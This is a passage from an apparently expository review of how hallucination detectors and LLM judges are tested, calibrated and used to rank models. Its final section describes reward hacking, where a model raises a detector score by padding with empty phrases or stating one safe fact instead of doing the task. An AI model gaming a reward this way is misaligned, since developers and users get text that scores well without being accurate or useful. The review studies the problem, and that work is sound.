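|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
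| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Bespoke-7B and UniEval scores barely changed under most of the alterations, but AlignScore's average fell by more than a quarter when GPT-4o paraphrased the summary. These averages understate how much the scores changed, because increases on some summaries cancel out decreases on others. Mujahid and colleagues also measured the size of the changes regardless of direction. They found that scores were least stable on legal texts and most stable on scientific ones, where several papers often repeat the same fact.

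Many of the negated summaries are wrong, so the large drops in the last column may be correct, although the researchers interpret them as the worst failures. In one summary, neural networks that "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" became networks that do not learn from them. An entailment model classified between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other change. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning, but this does not explain the neural network example. If many others are like it, Bespoke-7B and UniEval were often right to lower their scores, and the problem is with AlignScore, which rated the negated summaries of the stories slightly higher than the originals.

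The study also tested how detectors perform when the evidence is spread over a long text. Most detectors cannot process a whole judgment at once, so for each sentence of a summary, the researchers retrieved the most similar sentences from the source, added some surrounding text, and kept the highest score. AlignScore's average score for the summaries of judgments rose from 0.36 with no surrounding text to 0.64 with two extra sentences on each side. The trained version of SummaC stayed at 0.33 or 0.34, so it apparently did not use the extra context.

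Bespoke-7B accepts much longer texts, which allows a more direct comparison. On the stories, its average score for the summaries was 0.19 when the input included two extra sentences on each side and 0.56 when it included the full document. People wrote these summaries, so most of the claims in them are probably supported. The lower score therefore suggests that the detector often rejected claims because its input lacked some of the evidence.

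Detectors had more trouble with broad claims than with specific ones in some texts. Mujahid and colleagues measured each summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences of its source. A high average suggests a general statement with evidence in many places. On the judgments, detector scores fell as this average rose, particularly for AlignScore and BARTScore. The same pattern was weaker on the stories. On the scientific papers, several detectors scored broad claims higher, perhaps because more than one paper made the same point.

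Nobody labelled the claims in this study, so a low score for a broad claim could also mean that the claim was an overgeneralisation. More context could also make a detector accept unsupported claims along with supported ones. The amount and location of the evidence affected the scores considerably, but the scores don't measure how often the final verdicts were right.

### Planted errors

Planting an error in a correct text gives a more direct test of detection, because the right verdict for each version is known in advance. Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Mirage?*, did this on a large scale with LLM-Oasis, a collection based on 81,275 passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4 processed each passage in four steps:

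1. It listed the atomic claims, about eight per passage.
2. It made a subtle but important change to one claim, so that the claim became false.
3. It paraphrased the whole passage.
4. It wrote a second version of the paraphrase that differed only in the false claim.

In one passage, the Amazon rainforest spans nine countries and Brazil has 60% of it. GPT-4's false version reads just as smoothly but puts most of the forest in Peru. GPT-4 was told not to use simple negations or change names, dates or numbers, but this example does change a name.

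Five linguists checked a sample from each step, and the researchers built a test set of about 2,000 items from the examples in which nobody had found a mistake. They gave detectors either a whole text alone, a whole text with 30 retrieved passages, or one claim with the exact passage needed to check it. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Whole text alone | Whole text with retrieved passages | One claim with exact evidence |
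|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.2% | 58.8% | 91.8% |
| Phi-4 | 57.2% | 57.6% | 84.1% |
| Small models trained on LLM-Oasis | | 69.2% | 93.3% |

The language models could compare a claim with its evidence, but struggled to find one false claim in an otherwise true text. Poor retrieval explains little of this, since the search found the right passage about 95% of the time. Nearly all the models labeled texts factual too often.

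The small trained models work as a pipeline that rejects the text if any claim fails. Most of its decline from 93.3% to 69.2% follows from that rule. Suppose that it judges every claim correctly 93.3% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that each text has eight claims. Then:

- A true text passes if the pipeline accepts all eight claims, which happens 0.933⁸ ≈ 57% of the time.
- A text with one false claim fails unless the pipeline accepts all eight, so it fails 1 − 0.067 × 0.933⁷ ≈ 96% of the time.
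- The balanced accuracy is the average of the two, about 77%.

A detector that scores very well on single claims can therefore wrongly flag a large share of correct texts. Errors in extraction and retrieval could explain the rest of the decline.

Models newer than GPT-4o still have difficulty with planted errors. Qiu and colleagues, whose agent tests were described earlier, had language models plant errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. The errors ranged from obvious ones, such as a large change to a number, to subtle ones, such as a slightly wrong attribute. Of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an accuracy of about 84%, and most others scored between 50% and 70%, with half a point given for answering "uncertain". Finding and correcting the wrong words was harder.

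These models had no reference document, so their scores partly measure facts the models learned in training. LLM-Oasis better measures how well a model can use evidence. In Qiu and colleagues' test, access to web search improved the results but did not solve the problem.

### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error may be easier or harder to find than the errors that models make in normal use. The simplest way to plant one is to replace an answer with the answer to a different question. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how similar in meaning an answer is to its source. They caught swapped answers without any false alarms. When ChatGPT wrote the false answers, which stayed on topic and differed from correct ones only in a detail, the same approach wrongly flagged every correct answer. Detectors based on similarity are unusually weak at catching such subtle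 errors, but the result shows that testing with crude errors can greatly overstate how well a detector works.

LLM-Oasis avoids that problem by making its errors subtle and plausible. It may have the opposite problem, since each false text contains exactly one error, while a hallucinating model often makes several. It also tests detectors on equal numbers of true and false texts, so its accuracy scores do not measure what share of flags would be correct when errors are rare.

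The evidence is mixed on Belikova and Rykov's warning that detectors may only learn to recognise the method of insertion. Lin and colleagues trained detectors on peer reviews in which Qwen3-32B had planted false statements about the submitted paper. The detectors did almost as well when Mistral or Llama models had planted the errors, so they had not just learned patterns specific to Qwen's errors. A Qwen3-32B detector trained only on planted errors also caught all 20 genuine errors in Lin and colleagues' real reviews, which came from a different conference.

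It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the clean reviews, or about 250, so only about 7% of its flags were right. What it learned from planted errors carried over to real ones, but not well enough to make the flags useful by themselves. Qiu and colleagues found that training on their planted errors helped models recognise the same patterns but did not reliably help with other kinds of data.

### References that contradict what the judge knows

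A language model brings its own knowledge to every check. To see whether this interferes, Ramprasad and Wallace altered the reference instead of the summary. They used claims from Wikipedia, which GPT-4o-mini had probably seen in training, along with false versions of the claims and documents rewritten to support the false versions. With the accession of Mary I as an illustration, this gives four combinations:

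| Reference | Summary | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Mary became queen in 1553 | 1553 | supported |
| Original: Mary became queen in 1553 | 1563 | unsupported |
| Altered: Mary became queen in 1563 | 1563 | supported |
| Altered: Mary became queen in 1563 | 1553 | unsupported |

GPT-4o-mini's scores for supported and unsupported summaries were much closer together when the reference was false. The unsupported summary outscored the supported one in 0.2% of the ordinary pairs and about 3% of the altered ones. A judge that relied only on the reference would separate the summaries equally clearly in both cases.

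So the judge still ranked 97% of the altered pairs correctly. But a detector normally has to classify one summary at a time, and a smaller gap between the scores makes it harder to choose a threshold that separates them.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran a similar test on 13 judges, with short reference answers instead of documents. They replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one, either plausible or random, and told the judge to mark a candidate answer against it. For a question about a goalkeeper, a plausible replacement for Gianluigi Buffon was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random one was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. People checked all the replacements and the resulting labels.

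The table shows the most accuracy that five of the judges lost on any of four question sets:

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 points | 13.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 points | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 13.8 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |

The judges' most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the reference exactly. The loss nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's prior knowledge, so the judges could follow the instructions, but they failed when the reference conflicted with that knowledge. Losses were also larger for well-known people and for facts that do not change.

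Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges have this weakness, but judging by their figures for GPT-5, it has nearly disappeared in at least one newer model. Reasoning may partly explain this, given the difference between the two Qwen models. But asking an older model to reason is not enough. When GPT-4o had to explain its thinking before answering, its loss from random replacements on science questions grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

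It is less clear how well current models set aside their knowledge when the reference is a longer passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, asked models to answer multiple-choice questions using only a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's knowledge than when the passage agreed with that knowledge. The models were answering questions rather than judging text, but a model that checks a summary must also rely only on the reference.

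Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 answers with human ones. In their example, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended motor oil and sandpaper. An answer repeated this advice, and GPT-4o marked it as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the answer with the reference, which was "Yes". Many people would want a judge to reject dangerous advice, but the same behavior does harm when the reference is right and the model's knowledge is out of date, as it might be after a medical guideline changes a dose.

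## Using detectors to compare and rank models

Developers who compare models usually want one number for each, such as the share of its answers that a judge accepts. False alarms and missed errors partly cancel out in this average, but it is still skewed if the judge generally flags too much or too little, or treats one model's writing more harshly than another's.

### FACTS Grounding

One of the best documented of these scores comes from FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard built by researchers at Google. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 tasks, all written by people. Each task gives the model a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. In one, a user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for human window cleaners.

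The documents average 2,500 tokens, run up to 32,000, and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The writers avoided requests that need creativity, expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. About half of the tasks are private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them.

A judge model reads the document, the request and the answer, and decides whether the whole answer is grounded. An answer with even one ungrounded claim fails, whatever its length. A model's score is the share of its answers that pass, averaged over several judges. Version 1 of the test used judges from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) because models tend to favour their own writing. In this test, the judges rated their own answers about 3% higher on average.

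If judges checked only grounding, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. FACTS Grounding gives the example of a request for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell, where the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but useless. Its judges therefore also check whether each answer addresses the request, and an answer fails if all three reject it. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, although less than a point separated them both before and after.

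The check is lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tried it on 450 labelled answers, and GPT-4o appears to have recognised only 19% of the evasive ones. Since all three judges must agree to disqualify an answer, the check could have caught no more than that 19%. The paper doesn't say which class its error rates refer to, but under the opposite reading, most answers would have been disqualified.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a related test of questions about images that handles evasive answers more directly. People listed the essential facts for each question, and an answer passes only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% to 58.8%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% to 67.7%). GPT-5 therefore ranks higher if the score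 counts only contradictions. If the score also counts omissions, Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly ahead (46.9% to 44.1%), though the difference is within the margin of error.

### Same tasks, new judges

Version 2 of FACTS Grounding, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, keeps the tasks but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. To choose them, the researchers tested several models and two prompts against human labels on 320 answers. The paper reports only percentages, but a split of 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded answers reproduces them. The counts in this table and the calculations from them below assume this split and do not appear in the paper.

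| Judge | Version | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly flagged, of 252 | Share reported as grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 | 64% |
| Human labels | | | | 79% |

GPT-5 flags 115 answers as ungrounded, 46 of them correctly. It catches far more errors than any judge from version 1, but it rates only 64% of the answers as grounded, compared with 79% in the human labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro flags too few answers and misses 58 of the 68 ungrounded ones.

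Averaged over each version's judges, the score for these 320 answers would be 86% with version 1 and 70% with version 2. Switching from version 1 to version 2 could therefore lower a model's score by 16 points without any change in its answers. Neither version is clearly closer to the human figure, since version 1 is 7 points too high and version 2 is 8 points too low.

The new judges are still the better choice for comparing models because they measure larger gaps between models, which are easier to distinguish from chance. If the true error rates of two models differ by 10 points, the gap a judge measures is 10 points multiplied by the difference between its detection rate and its false alarm rate. This averages 1.3 points for the version 1 judges in the table and 3.6 points for the version 2 judges.

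The prompt matters about as much as the model. Cheng and colleagues call their new prompt a slight modification of the old one, but with the old prompt, GPT-5 caught only 19 of the ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 18 of the grounded ones. It would therefore have reported 88% of answers as grounded instead of 64%. Jacovi and colleagues had earlier tried seven prompts for version 1, and GPT-4o caught 68% of the ungrounded answers with the prompt they chose and 2% with another.

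The researchers selected judges by macro F1, but two judges with nearly the same macro F1 can produce very different scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt was within half a point of GPT-5 on macro F1, and it would have labeled 87% of the answers as grounded.

### Working back to the true error rate

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect from the score. Let p be the true share of ungrounded answers, d the judge's detection rate and a its false alarm rate. In this formula, f stands for the share of all answers that the judge flags. The flags come from two sources, ungrounded answers that the judge catches and grounded answers that it wrongly flags:

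f = p·d + (1 − p)·a

Solving for p gives

p = (f − a) / (d − a).

For GPT-5 on the 320 answers, f is 115/320 = 0.359, d is 46/68 = 0.676 and a is 69/252 = 0.274. The formula gives

p = (0.359 − 0.274) / (0.676 − 0.274) ≈ 0.21,

which matches the human figure of 68 in 320. It has to match, because d and a come from the same 320 answers. The formula is useful only when someone measures d and a on a small labelled sample and then applies them to a much larger unlabelled one.

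Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and epidemiologists have used it since (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for language models and added confidence intervals. The correction requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning that d is larger than a (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

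The correction works best when d and a are far apart. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 87% of the similar ones (d) and wrongly labelled 3% of the others as similar (a). The researchers then used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Because d and a are 84 points apart, small errors in either rate hardly affect the result.

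GPT-5's detection rate on FACTS Grounding is only 40 points higher than its false alarm rate, so the correction is sensitive to small errors in either rate. If the false alarm rate on a new set of answers were 22% instead of 27%, the corrected estimate of ungrounded answers would be 30% instead of 21% for the same share of flags. The detection rate is also uncertain. It was measured on 68 answers, so chance alone could move it by about 11 points in either direction.

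The formula is also of little use when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked customer transaction agents and reported no defects in a batch of conversations. Other evidence showed that the judge recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. A judge that misses so much may return no flags whether defects are rare or common, so the paper concludes that a reported rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate.

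### When error rates change between models

The formula assumes that d and a are the same for the new answers as for the labelled sample. The FACTS Grounding researchers measured the version 1 judges twice, first on about 400 answers and then on the 320 in the table above, which allows a direct test of this assumption.

| Judge | Detection rate, first sample | Detection rate, second sample | False alarm rate, first sample | False alarm rate, second sample |
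|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 29% | 17% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 28% | 11% | 21% |

All three detection rates fell by about half or more. Part of the drop may have occurred because Jacovi and colleagues picked the best of seven prompts on the first sample, which inflated the rates on that sample. Newer models may also make errors that are harder to spot.

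Correcting the second set of scores with the first set of rates gives badly wrong estimates. GPT-4o flagged 15.3% of the second sample, but its earlier false alarm rate was 17.2%, so the formula gives an impossible error share of −4%. The usual practice is to replace a negative result with zero, which would mean estimating that none of the answers were ungrounded, although human annotators labeled 21% as ungrounded. The result for Gemini 1.5 Pro is also negative.

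The published scores for version 2 show the same problem. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, so 63.8% of its answers failed. But even if all of o3's answers had been ungrounded, judges with the detection rates in the earlier table would have flagged only 58% of them on average. Disqualified answers also count as failures, which could explain part of the gap, but in version 1 they lowered a model's score by no more than 5%. More likely, the judges flag o3's answers at different rates than they flagged answers in the labelled sample.

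Godbole and Jia provide evidence that a detector's false alarm rate can depend on which model wrote the text. In the part of RAGTruth where models answer everyday questions from retrieved passages, human annotators found errors in 0.6% of GPT-4's sentences and 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's. Used as a detector, GPT-4-turbo flagged 3.2% and 21.0%, which widened the gap between the two models from 3 points to about 18. Even if it caught every real error, it must have wrongly flagged at least 18% of Llama's correct sentences, compared with at most about 3% of GPT-4's. Bespoke-7B, which is not related to GPT-4, flagged 4.3% and 26.2%, so the pattern is probably not just a bias in GPT-4-turbo toward text from a related model. Some of the apparent false alarms on Llama's text may be real errors that annotators missed, as they did elsewhere in the paper's datasets.

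Godbole and Jia then tested the correction. They measured Bespoke-7B's error rates on the output of one model, used them to correct the estimates for the five others, and repeated this with each model in turn. They compared this with moving the detector's threshold until it flagged as many of the one model's sentences as the annotators had. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between the estimates and the error rates the annotators found.

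| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Correction formula | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to everyday questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of restaurants and bars | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse in three of the four parts, while the adjusted threshold improved them in all four. The worst results came from measuring the detector on a very accurate model. With GPT-3.5, which made errors in 0.8% of its sentences about CNN and Daily Mail articles, the corrected figures for the other models were off by 66 points on average, because so few errors give almost no information about the detection rate. Godbole and Jia advise against measuring the detector on the model with the lowest error rate.

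Setting the threshold to maximize balanced accuracy on the labelled sentences made the estimated error rates less accurate in every part. The threshold that best separates good sentences from bad ones may not give the correct error rate, because the estimate is correct only when missed errors and false alarms are equal in number.

A bad correction for a judge's errors can strengthen a false conclusion about which model is better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

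The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's outputs than Qwen's. The gap between its detection and false alarm rates was only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. Dividing by a small gap magnifies any mismatch in the rates, so Fiedler recommends measuring the gap for each model compared and reporting it next to the score.

Separate rates did not rescue the formula in this case, because the confidence interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the accuracy that people measured on a labelled sample of the model's own answers. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the unlabelled answers and its average on the labelled ones:

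estimate = human average + λ · (judge's average on new answers − judge's average on labelled answers).

When the judge is poor, the weight λ shrinks towards zero, which leaves the human result almost unchanged instead of magnifying the judge's errors. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 5. The method needs human labels for every model, so it saves less human labelling than using the judge alone.

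### Large differences and small ones

A detector that misestimates models' error rates can still be used to compare the models if it ranks them correctly. Godbole and Jia tested this on eight datasets with six models each. For each pair of models, they checked whether the detector's verdicts and the human labels led to the same conclusion about whether the models had a statistically significant difference, meaning one unlikely to be due to chance. As detectors, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong on average, and Bespoke-7B got 20% wrong.

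In all of these mistakes, the detector either reported a difference that the labels did not show or missed one that they did. Neither detector reversed a significant difference. The paper says this is true of all the detectors it tested, but its detailed results include one reversal, by the smaller MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

A detector can make models with similar error rates appear to differ, as happened with the dialogue summaries in TofuEval-MediaSum. For each of six summarisers, annotators found errors in 18.6% to 20.4% of sentences, and no pair differed significantly. With GPT-4-turbo as the detector, the measured error rates were 11% to 13% for five of them and 6.3% for the sixth. A developer relying on these figures would have concluded that the sixth summariser made about half as many errors as the others.

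The gap is more extreme for two GPT-4 systems in ExpertQA. Their error rates were 22.1% and 20.3% according to human annotators, but 74.8% and 18.7% according to Bespoke-7B. The system names suggest that the first wrote its answers and then looked for sources, while the second read the sources first. Answers written without sources would naturally be further from the sources' wording, which detectors tend to penalise. This explanation is plausible, but Godbole and Jia did not test it.

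Detectors can also misrepresent how much room for improvement remains. The best of the six TofuEval-MediaSum summarisers made errors in 18.6% of its sentences. The lowest rate was 6.3% according to GPT-4-turbo, which would make the task look nearly solved, and 29.7% according to MiniCheck-RoBERTa. The two detectors have nearly the same balanced accuracy on this dataset. The discrepancies are larger when one bad sentence fails a whole summary. GPT-4-turbo found an error in 19% of one summariser's outputs, while people found one in 49%.

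Detectors are much more reliable for comparing models whose error rates differ widely. In LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, error rates as judged by humans ranged from 7.4% for WebGPT, which could search the web, to 78.9% for a version of GPT-3. Bespoke-7B ranked all 15 pairs of models correctly. Across six datasets with a reasonable spread of error rates, GPT-4-turbo's estimates had an average correlation of 0.93 with the rates based on human judgments.

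FACTS Grounding shows a similar pattern. The three judges in version 1 disagreed widely about absolute scores. For example, the Gemini judge accepted about 70% of o1-preview's answers, while GPT-4o accepted only about half. But all three judges ranked o1-mini and o1-preview below the other seven models, on both the public and the private tasks. GPT-4o did so even though OpenAI made it and both o1 models. A difference that holds across judges and runs against a judge's likely bias is fairly good evidence that the models really differ.

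Cost is the other main argument for these scores. Annotators for FActScore received $4 per biography, and at that price one pass over the 1,719 FACTS tasks would cost about $6,900. GPT-6 Sol cost about $4.10 per 1,000 answers in the 2026 comparison of decision models, so at that price the same pass would cost about $7. The FACTS documents are longer than those in either study, but the gap is large enough that automated scoring would still be much cheaper. A developer can therefore test every new version of a model, or run a new judge over old answers to make the scores comparable again, which few teams could afford to do with human annotators.

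It makes sense to spend some of the savings on human labels. Godbole and Jia recommend checking the detector's verdicts on text from each model before claiming that one hallucinates less than another. This check matters most when scores are close, as they often are among leading models.

### Leaderboards and system cards

In the standings that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, these were the grounding scores for some of the 15 models:

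| Model | Grounding score | Average of all four FACTS tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 52.0% |

The average combines scores for grounding, questions about images, questions answered from memory, and questions that need a web search. Gemini 3 Pro led overall but ranked fourth in grounding, behind an older and smaller Gemini model. For choosing a model to summarise documents, the first column is the most relevant.

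The four models with the highest grounding scores all come from Google and OpenAI, which made the judges, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are themselves the judges. Version 2 no longer has a judge from Anthropic, so if judges score models from their own family higher, only Google and OpenAI would benefit. Such a bias can't explain the whole ranking, because OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 scored poorly. But a bias as large as the 3% in version 1 could reorder the three models between 69% and 70%.

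The published margins of error, about 2 points in most cases, do not account for mistakes by the judges. They are about the size one would expect from the number of tasks alone. Changing the judge can shift a score by several times that margin, as the comparison of versions 1 and 2 shows.

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs a leaderboard that covers only summaries. Jacovi and colleagues contrast it with their own, which is broader. Vectara's leaderboard ranks models by how often the company's trained detector flags a summary as unsupported by its source. Using one detector keeps the scores consistent, but any bias in that detector affects every score, and there is no second detector that could reveal it.

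AI companies also publish factuality scores in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. OpenAI has used a grader with web access to check claims in answers to prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures from the card for GPT-5.2:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
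| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The improvement ranges from 21% to 47%, depending on the column and the earlier model. A grader that flags 0.8% of all claims can wrongly flag at most about 0.8% of the correct ones. In Godbole and Jia's study, the false alarm rates of GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B ranged from 2% to 47%, depending on the dataset. A grader with so few false alarms may be very good, or it may flag too little and miss many errors. The 0.8% is hard to interpret as an error rate without knowing what share of errors the grader detects, though a fall from 1.5% to 0.8% could still reflect real progress.

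In 2026, OpenAI reported relative improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Both sets of prompts concentrate on cases where errors could do serious harm or are already known, so they are useful for finding improvements but not for estimating how often a typical user encounters an error.

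Scores from different system cards are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its own, because the policies, graders and datasets change over time. The card therefore includes new results for some earlier models. The same caution should apply to factuality scores, which depend just as much on the grader. Less than three weeks after publication, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had configured the original runs incorrectly.

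Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview relies more on questions with short, known answers, according to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. These scores should be more reliable because a judge can compare a name or a date with a reference answer much more easily than it can check a long text. However, they are less representative of how people use chatbots, since they are weak evidence of accuracy in summaries or long explanations.

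The way these tests score questions that a model declines to answer can reverse a ranking. On questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, Mythos Preview gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. It had the lowest error rate of the models compared, partly because it attempted fewer questions. On the FACTS test of answering from memory, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined far more often, and of the questions each model attempted, it got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%.

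### Weighting errors by severity

Most of these scores treat all errors alike. In the FACTS test with images, one answer included all four essential facts about a mural and otherwise described it correctly, but failed because it said the artist's black signature was white. An answer that invented the whole mural would have received the same mark. The "major error" column in OpenAI's figures helps separate such cases, but it uses only one cut-off for severity.

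Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, go further. They gave four models photographs of 200 handwritten prescriptions from clinics in India and had each model fill in a form with fixed fields, three times per prescription. People had already transcribed the prescriptions, so a program could compare the fields by fixed rules, without a model as judge. Somil and colleagues sorted the invented entries into three tiers by the harm they might do:

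| Model | Medication: invented drugs or wrong active ingredients | Clinical: invented symptoms, diagnoses or tests | Administrative: invented details of the clinic or doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 595 | 325 | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 790 | 381 | 1,771 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 833 | 474 | 1,837 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 892 | 770 | 2,211 |

GPT-5.6 makes fewer errors in total than Gemini 3.1 Pro but more that could hurt a patient. The researchers report the tiers separately, but in a combined score, counting each medication error twice would be just enough to put Gemini ahead. Claude Opus 5 has the most inventions by a wide margin, but it would overtake GPT-5.6 if a medication error counted about ten times as much as any other. The ranking therefore depends on a medical judgement about how much worse a wrong drug is than a wrong address.

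The tiers are still coarse. Most errors in the medication tier are wrong active ingredients for real drugs. The prescriptions usually gave only a brand name, so the models had to supply the ingredient themselves, and Somil and colleagues attribute most of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of drugs. A wrong ingredient could be harmless or dangerous, but the tier counts it as one error either way.

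A model that invents less may also omit more. Muse Spark 1.2 had the fewest inventions in every tier, but it also left the most fields blank where the handwriting was difficult but still readable by a human (24%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). For a pharmacist, a missing dose may be safer than an invented one, because a blank field is easy to see.

Severity tiers would be harder to apply to free text. In RxScribe Bench, the form determines each entry's tier in advance, but a judge reading a summary would have to decide both whether a claim is supported and how much harm it could do. Each model's score would depend on two uncertain judgements instead of one.

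## Using detectors as a training reward

When a detector is used in training, its score can determine what a model learns to write, whereas the texts in a benchmark are not written to score well on it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and the training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

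When developers compare models, the claims that a detector wrongly accepts and those it wrongly flags partly cancel out. They don't cancel out in training, because the model moves towards text that the detector wrongly accepts and away from text that it wrongly flags. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task better, which it could do here by adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses".

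A model can exploit the reward even when the detector makes no mistakes. It can reach perfect precision by stating one safe fact and stopping, or by stating fifty true facts about something the prompt didn't ask about.

### Preparing examples in advance

It is safer to use the detector only to select training examples. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built FenCE, a detector that explains each verdict. They had Llama 3 8B write biographies and used FenCE to check every claim. For each claim that failed, they asked Llama whether it was factual, without showing it any evidence. If Llama answered "unknown", they deleted the claim, because training a model on facts it has barely learned may teach it to guess. Otherwise, they had Llama correct the claim using FenCE's explanation.

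FenCE then scored the original and revised biographies, and Llama was trained to prefer the ones with higher scores. On 100 new biographies, supported claims rose from 51.0% to 65.4% of the total, and from 17.8 to 20.4 per biography. The model wrote more about famous people and less about obscure ones, whom it more often declined to describe. Further rounds of revision kept improving the training examples, but the test results stopped improving after the third round.

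### A reward with three terms

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) used the detector VeriScore to score new answers throughout training. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so they ran its steps in parallel on 32 graphics cards and cut the time to under five seconds.

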